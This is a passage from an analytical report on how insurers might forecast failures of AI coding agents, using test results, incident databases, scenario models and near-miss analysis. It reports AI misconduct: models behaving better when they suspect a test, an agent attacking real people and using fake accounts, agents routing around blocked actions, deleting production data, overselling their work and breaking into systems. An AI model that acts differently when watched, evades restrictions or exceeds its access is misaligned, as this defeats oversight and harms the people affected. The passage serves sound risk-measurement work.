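A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that this happens in a share r of sessions. Then

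test rate = (1 − r) × rate when the model suspects nothing.

If the model suspects a test in 29% of sessions, the true failure rate is 1.4 times the test rate, which is a manageable error. But if the next version suspected a test in 90% of sessions, its test rate would fall by 86% even if it behaved no better in real use. The insurer would mistake this for a large improvement and cut the premium.

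Something like this may have affected tests of recent Claude models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute replayed its July incident in a simulation with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models also showed more awareness that they might be in a test, which generally led models not to attack. The institute thinks this may explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement. It left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because that model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

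Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the model recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to an insurer because better training should carry over to real use, while recognising a test would not. Counting only sessions in which the model expresses no suspicion would help, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

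A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, if the model misbehaves only because it believes nothing is real. Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and carried on. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because the July incident involved real people and some models mention being in a simulation even during real use.

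The replays also show that an easier test, asking the model what it would be wrong to do, can mislead. As evidence was added that the target was a real person, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would cause harm, but its attack rate did not change. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people, although the size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on how the question was worded. An insurer that relied on the answers would have been using a measure whose changes had almost no relation to changes in the attack rate.

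### When should a test outweigh the predecessor's record?

A test should get more weight than the predecessor's record when its prediction error is smaller. The record's error comes from the change between versions and from chance in the predecessor's failure count. If failure rates typically change by a factor of about 1.5 at each release, as in the earlier example, these two sources of error give the following limits for s.

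| Failures in the predecessor's record | The test gets more weight if s is below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | about 1.4 |

With six failures, a test with an s of 0.5 gets about 57% of the weight and the predecessor 43%, if their errors are independent. For rarer failures, even a crude test is better than the predecessor's record, but s is also hardest to estimate for those failures. Six past versions averaging 0.6 failures each would supply fewer than four in total, far too few to fit a line. The insurer then has to use the s of a more common failure, or judge s by how closely the test resembles real work.

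After a major change in how developers build or train a model, its predecessor's record is less relevant, which would normally be a reason to rely more on tests. But the same change can also make test results a poor guide to behaviour in deployment, for example if the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested. When both the record and the tests are doubtful, a gradual release is safer than relying on either, because it adds real experience while few customers are exposed.

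For an ordinary release, the firm doesn't have to choose between the two. It can run the same test on the old and new versions and use the ratio to adjust the old record:

new rate ≈ old rate × (new test rate / old test rate)^b.

Scaling the old version's real failure rate by the change in test failures cancels any difference between the test and real use that affects both versions equally. Suppose the old version lost data five times per million tasks, and test failures fall from 25% to 12%. With a slope of 1, real failures fall in the same proportion as test failures, so the estimate is 2.4 per million. With a slope of 0.5, they fall by less, and the estimate is about 3.5. An insurer without a calibrated test could use a slope of 0.5 when the new version appears safer, since the model may have recognised the test, and a slope of 1 when it appears more dangerous.

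## How can failures of future versions be forecast, and how can the forecast be checked?

An insurer setting next year's premiums has to allow for models that haven't been released yet. As with past incidents, the expected number of reports is exposure times failure rate times the chance of being reported, but the insurer now has to forecast all three, each with its own range. On a log scale the product becomes a sum, so the variances add if the three errors are independent. For example, if the insurer expects its customers to run 50 million tasks on the next version, with five data losses per million tasks and about a fifth of losses reported, it should expect about 50 reports.

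| Quantity | Central estimate | Spread on log scale | 95% range, either way | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 50 million tasks | 0.4 | 2.2-fold | 13% |
| Failure rate | 5 per million | 0.9 | 5.8-fold | 66% |
| Chance of being reported | 20% | 0.5 | 2.7-fold | 20% |
| Reports | 50 | 1.1 | 8.7-fold | |

The last spread is √(0.16 + 0.81 + 0.25), or about 1.1. The insurer should therefore expect from 6 to 435 reports. The average is about 92 because the high outcomes lie further from the middle than the low ones.

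Two thirds of the forecast's variance comes from uncertainty about the failure rate. The spread of 0.9 for that rate is about what the hierarchical model gave for a family with two earlier versions. More history would barely lower it, but a good test could. Halving the spread would narrow the forecast to a factor of 4.6 in either direction, while knowing both exposure and reporting perfectly would narrow it only to a factor of 5.8.

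The errors in the exposure and failure-rate forecasts may not be independent. Customers give a more capable version more work and harder work, so exposure and the failure rate could both exceed their forecasts. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors widens the range to almost 12-fold.

### Forecasting the AI Incident Database

Incident forecasting is routine in other safety-critical fields, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), but research on AI incidents has mostly dealt with categories and causes. In an early attempt at forecasting, a hackathon team fitted a model to the AI Incident Database and described the model in November 2025 and January 2026.

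The team used a Poisson model of yearly totals with a bend in 2021, when growth sped up. In simplified form,

log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × years since 2021,

where the last term is zero before 2021. After the bend, the expected total grows by a constant factor each year. A second model divides each total among seven kinds of risk, with extra weight for kinds that have recently surged.

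To test the method, the team predicted each year's incident count from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204, and the actual counts in the database were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. But the extrapolation was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the method's advantage comes entirely from 2024.

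The check on the model's ranges is weaker still. The team adjusted the ranges' width until the 90% ranges contained all three results, which guarantees a good score on those three years. Even without the adjustment, ranges that really hold only 70% of outcomes would contain all three about a third of the time. The ranges also become narrower relative to the forecast further ahead, although uncertainty should grow. Their average relative width was 1.68 one year ahead, while the range for 2030 (1,250 to 2,500 incidents) is only about 0.66 times as wide as its median of 1,902.

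The team describes the 2030 range as a six- to elevenfold increase over the 215 incidents in 2024, but it is a four- to eightfold increase over the 302 incidents the team forecast for 2025.

Later counts allow a partial check of the forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, so the forecast was about 17% too low, even though the year was nearly over when the team made it. Stanford's series differs slightly from the team's, with 233 incidents for 2024. Stanford recorded 55% growth from 2024 to 2025, while the team had forecast 40%.

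The forecast for 2026 was 438 incidents. The last entry added to the AI Incident Database in January was number 1361, according to Atherton, and the newest on its front page in mid-November was number 1828, so the editors had added 467 incidents in nine and a half months. Many of these happened before 2026, however. Of the first 122 entries that Atherton lists for May to July, about 60% are dated 2026. At that share, the 467 would include about 280 incidents from 2026, with six weeks of the year and all the late reports still to come, so the forecast could still turn out close. The same 122 entries include 37 incidents from 2025, so that year's total was still growing in mid-2026, and the first forecast probably missed by more than 17%.

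The team acknowledges that the model predicts only the number of reports. It also notes that one person compiled about half of the reports in the database, so the forecast partly predicts how much work a few people will do. The model's design also prevents the forecast total from falling. A regulator could use the forecast to plan how many staff it needs to read reports, but an insurer would learn almost nothing from it about the next version of a coding agent.

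The forecasts by category are just as easy to misread, because neither a category's share of incidents nor its number of incidents is a failure rate. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share involving fraud has risen since 2022. The team forecasts that safety failures and limitations of AI systems will fall from 19% of incidents in 2024 to 11% in 2030, even as their number rises from 40 to 206.

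### Building an estimate from the steps of an accident

A trend line is no help with a harm that has happened once or never. For such cases Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a scenario model, which estimates each step on the way to the harm separately. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, which they cut to a few representative ones.
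2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the steps that must succeed and the damage.
3. Estimate every quantity for attackers without AI.
4. Pick a measure of AI ability, such as a benchmark, for each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantity changes as AI ability rises.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, and sample from it thousands of times to get a range.

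The central calculation is

annual harm = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success,

where the chance of success is the product of the chances of the individual steps, each assuming that the step before it worked.

In the fifth step, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but no harder one, and estimate how likely an attacker using that model would be to succeed. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty. When a developer releases a new version, an analyst can look up its benchmark score and read off a forecast without needing any incidents. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to incident reports because reports are scarce and may be a poor guide to how a new model behaves.

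Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected annual damage from seven of them and lowered it for the other two. The decreases were partly an artifact of how the estimates were made. A language model playing five different experts produced most of the estimates, and its ranges were often narrower than those in the baseline, which removed the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

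Nine human experts also made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were combined, the increase in risk based on the experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

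The researchers tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is reassuring about gross errors, but they had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the reviewer said only that two of the three seemed a little high, even though one of those two had been raised from 50% to 85%.

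The firm in the earlier examples could use the same approach for the loss of a database and its backups, as at PocketOS. Suppose that in one task out of 100,000 the agent finds a credential it should not have, that it then deletes production data 5% of the time, and that the backups are within its reach in 10% of those cases. With 7.3 million tasks a year, the firm should expect

7.3 million × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.37

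total losses a year, or one every two to three years. If each of the three probabilities has a log spread of 0.7, meaning that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the 95% range is about 11-fold either way. That assumes independent errors. An expert who is too optimistic about one step is often too optimistic about the rest, and if the errors move together completely the range grows to about 60-fold. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing all the values in each sample from the same expert.

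Breaking an accident into steps also leaves out any route to it that nobody listed. Bayesian networks usually include a "leak" term for such routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and so probably understate rare, extreme losses. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model hides it, the risk estimate for every scenario that relies on the benchmark will be too low.

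### Learning from near misses

Nuclear engineers have a way to estimate rare accidents that relies less on imagination. Since 1979 a programme at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined events at power reactors, such as a backup generator that fails to start. For each event, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They call the event a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. Adding up the chances gives an estimate of the accident rate:

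accident rate ≈ sum of the chances / exposure.

Here is how it might look for two months, or 1.2 million tasks, at the firm.

| Near miss | Number | Chance of becoming a total loss | Expected total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions blocked a deletion | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Agent deleted data, backups out of reach | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Agent deleted data, backups under the same credential | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |

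The sum is 0.39, or about 0.33 total losses per million tasks. If the firm relied on the absence of total losses alone, it could say only that the rate is probably below 2.5 per million.

The improvement is smaller than it looks because a single event supplies three quarters of the estimate, and the 30% assigned to that event is a judgement. The 46 near misses carry about as much information as 1.7 equally serious ones, according to the formula used earlier for cases from different users.

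The method also requires the chance of escalation to stay the same, which is more plausible for a reactor than for an AI model, because a model that is blocked may try another way. OpenAI's model for very long tasks often did this when it met a restriction. A blocked deletion is much more likely to escalate in a version that behaves like that, so the old 0.1% would no longer apply.

The share of cases that are severe can vary even between similar agents. In the coding logs that Transluce studied, about 5% of the overselling cases in public sessions were severe, compared with roughly 2% in Transluce's own sessions. An insurer that applied the public rate to Transluce's sessions would have predicted two to three times as many severe cases as there were.

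Near misses help only if someone records them in enough detail. In mid-November, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database concerned agents that attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during a safety test by another firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch did not name the models in its account because it had not verified which ones were involved, so nobody can use the event to estimate a particular version's failure rate.

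Precursor analysis is therefore most useful for a new version as a source of tests. The firm can rebuild each near miss offline, remove the barrier that prevented the loss, and run the new version through it a few dozen times. These runs give a new estimate of the chance that a near miss becomes a loss, which replaces the estimate from the old version. The number of near misses per million tasks still comes from the log.

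### Scoring a forecaster

The only way to find out which of these methods deserve trust is to compare their past forecasts with what happened. The fair test is to go through the releases in order and predict each version's failures from earlier versions alone. The analyst must also choose discount factors and credibility weights without using later data, and use the incident data as they stood on the date of each forecast, which saved copies of a database make possible.

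The forecast should give a probability for each range of outcomes, because a single number can't be used to check whether the forecaster judged the uncertainty correctly. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked how many health-care incidents and hazards the OECD would record from February to May 2026. The OECD had recorded 103 in the same months of 2025. At one point the crowd gave a 0% chance to a total below 75 and a 7% chance to a total from 75 to 104, leaving 93% for 105 or more.

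A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, in the sense that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The simplest is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes outcome k has probability q(k) but reports p(k), the expected score is

Σ q(k) × ln p(k),

which is highest when p equals q.

The baseline for any forecast is that the next version will fail at the same rate as the last. In the 44-version cheating experiment, the previous version's rate predicted the next one better than the family mean did, so a more complicated method is justified only if it beats that baseline. Suppose the last version lost data six times. One forecaster predicts a Poisson count with a mean of six for the next version. Another also expects six, but allows the true rate to vary with a standard deviation of half its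 mean.

| Data losses by the new version | Probability, same rate | Probability, varying rate | Log-score advantage of varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 10% | −0.5 |
| 14 | 0.2% | 1.4% | +1.8 |
| 20 | 0.0004% | 0.17% | +6.1 |

The cautious forecast scores slightly worse than the other on each ordinary release but much better when the rate jumps. Its advantage on one version with 14 losses offsets its disadvantage on about four versions with six losses each. Comparing average errors would not show this difference, because both forecasts have the same mean.

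### Why the checks are weak

A firm that changes models every two months gets six results a year to check its forecasts against. An overconfident forecaster's "90%" ranges might contain the truth only 70% of the time. Over ten releases, this forecaster has a 38% chance of getting at least eight results inside the ranges, which would raise little suspicion. With 20 releases, a rule that rejects any forecaster with 15 or fewer results inside the ranges would catch this one about three times in four and wrongly reject a sound one 4% of the time. Collecting those 20 results would take more than three years, and developers may be training models quite differently by then.

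Forecasts of rare harms are especially hard to check. Suppose the true expectation is 0.1 disasters per version, and one forecaster says 0.1 while another says 0.05. There is a 37% chance of no disaster over ten versions, in which case the forecaster who said 0.05 gets the better score.

More data of the same kind would be of limited help. An insurer can score forecasts for hundreds of customers, but they all switch to the same new version, so one surprise affects every result. The cheating experiment has the same limitation, because the drop after July 2026 affected four model families, perhaps for a shared reason.

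The best available check is probably to test the same method on common failures, where each release clearly shows whether the forecast was right, and to publish forecasts before the results arrive. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions in advance for experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Accurate forecasts of common failures would not prove that a method works for rare disasters, but there is little reason to trust a method on rare disasters if it forecasts common failures poorly.

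### Failures that no record contains

Some failures are absent from the record because earlier versions were unable to cause them, so their absence is weak evidence about future versions. If older versions completed 50 million tasks without a certain failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06 failures per million tasks. But if none of those versions could work unattended for a week, the record includes no week-long work and can't provide a bound for failures specific to it.

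Scenario models can miss such failures too. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios favour familiar attacks over novel ones, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker. They thought this might be justified for the following 12 months because novel scenarios were probably a small part of the risk. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A model with only human attackers gave that event no probability, though one event doesn't show that novel attacks are a large part of the risk.

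The leak term is the simplest way to leave room. In the backup example, 0.37 expected losses a year means a 31% chance of at least one. If the firm adds a 10% chance of a total loss by some route it hasn't thought of, the combined chance is

1 − 0.69 × 0.90 ≈ 38%.

For a rarer accident, the leak makes up almost all of the forecast. When the listed routes add up to 0.1% and the leak is 1%, for example, further work on the listed routes would barely improve the forecast.

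A log of incidents gives some guidance on the size of the allowance. The Good-Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, puts the chance that the next case is of a new kind at

kinds seen exactly once / total cases.

If the firm has recorded 60 incidents and six of them are each the only one of their kind, about 10% of future incidents should be of new kinds. This estimate assumes that the next version's failures come from the same population as the old ones, so the true share is likely to be higher after a jump in ability. The estimate also does not predict how bad the new kinds will be.

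The severity of failures can matter more than their frequency. Fifty reported data losses at $20,000 each would cost the insurer $1 million. A 5% chance of an unfamiliar failure costing $10 million adds $500,000 to the expected cost, but no record supports either the 5% or the $10 million. A policy limit caps what the insurer would pay for such a failure, which is one reason insurers use limits when they can't estimate rare, large losses.

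The insurer can also state when its forecast stops applying. It might write that the estimate holds only for versions that work unattended for less than a day and cannot contact other agents. If a developer releases a version that fails either condition, the insurer knows before the first claim that it needs a new forecast.
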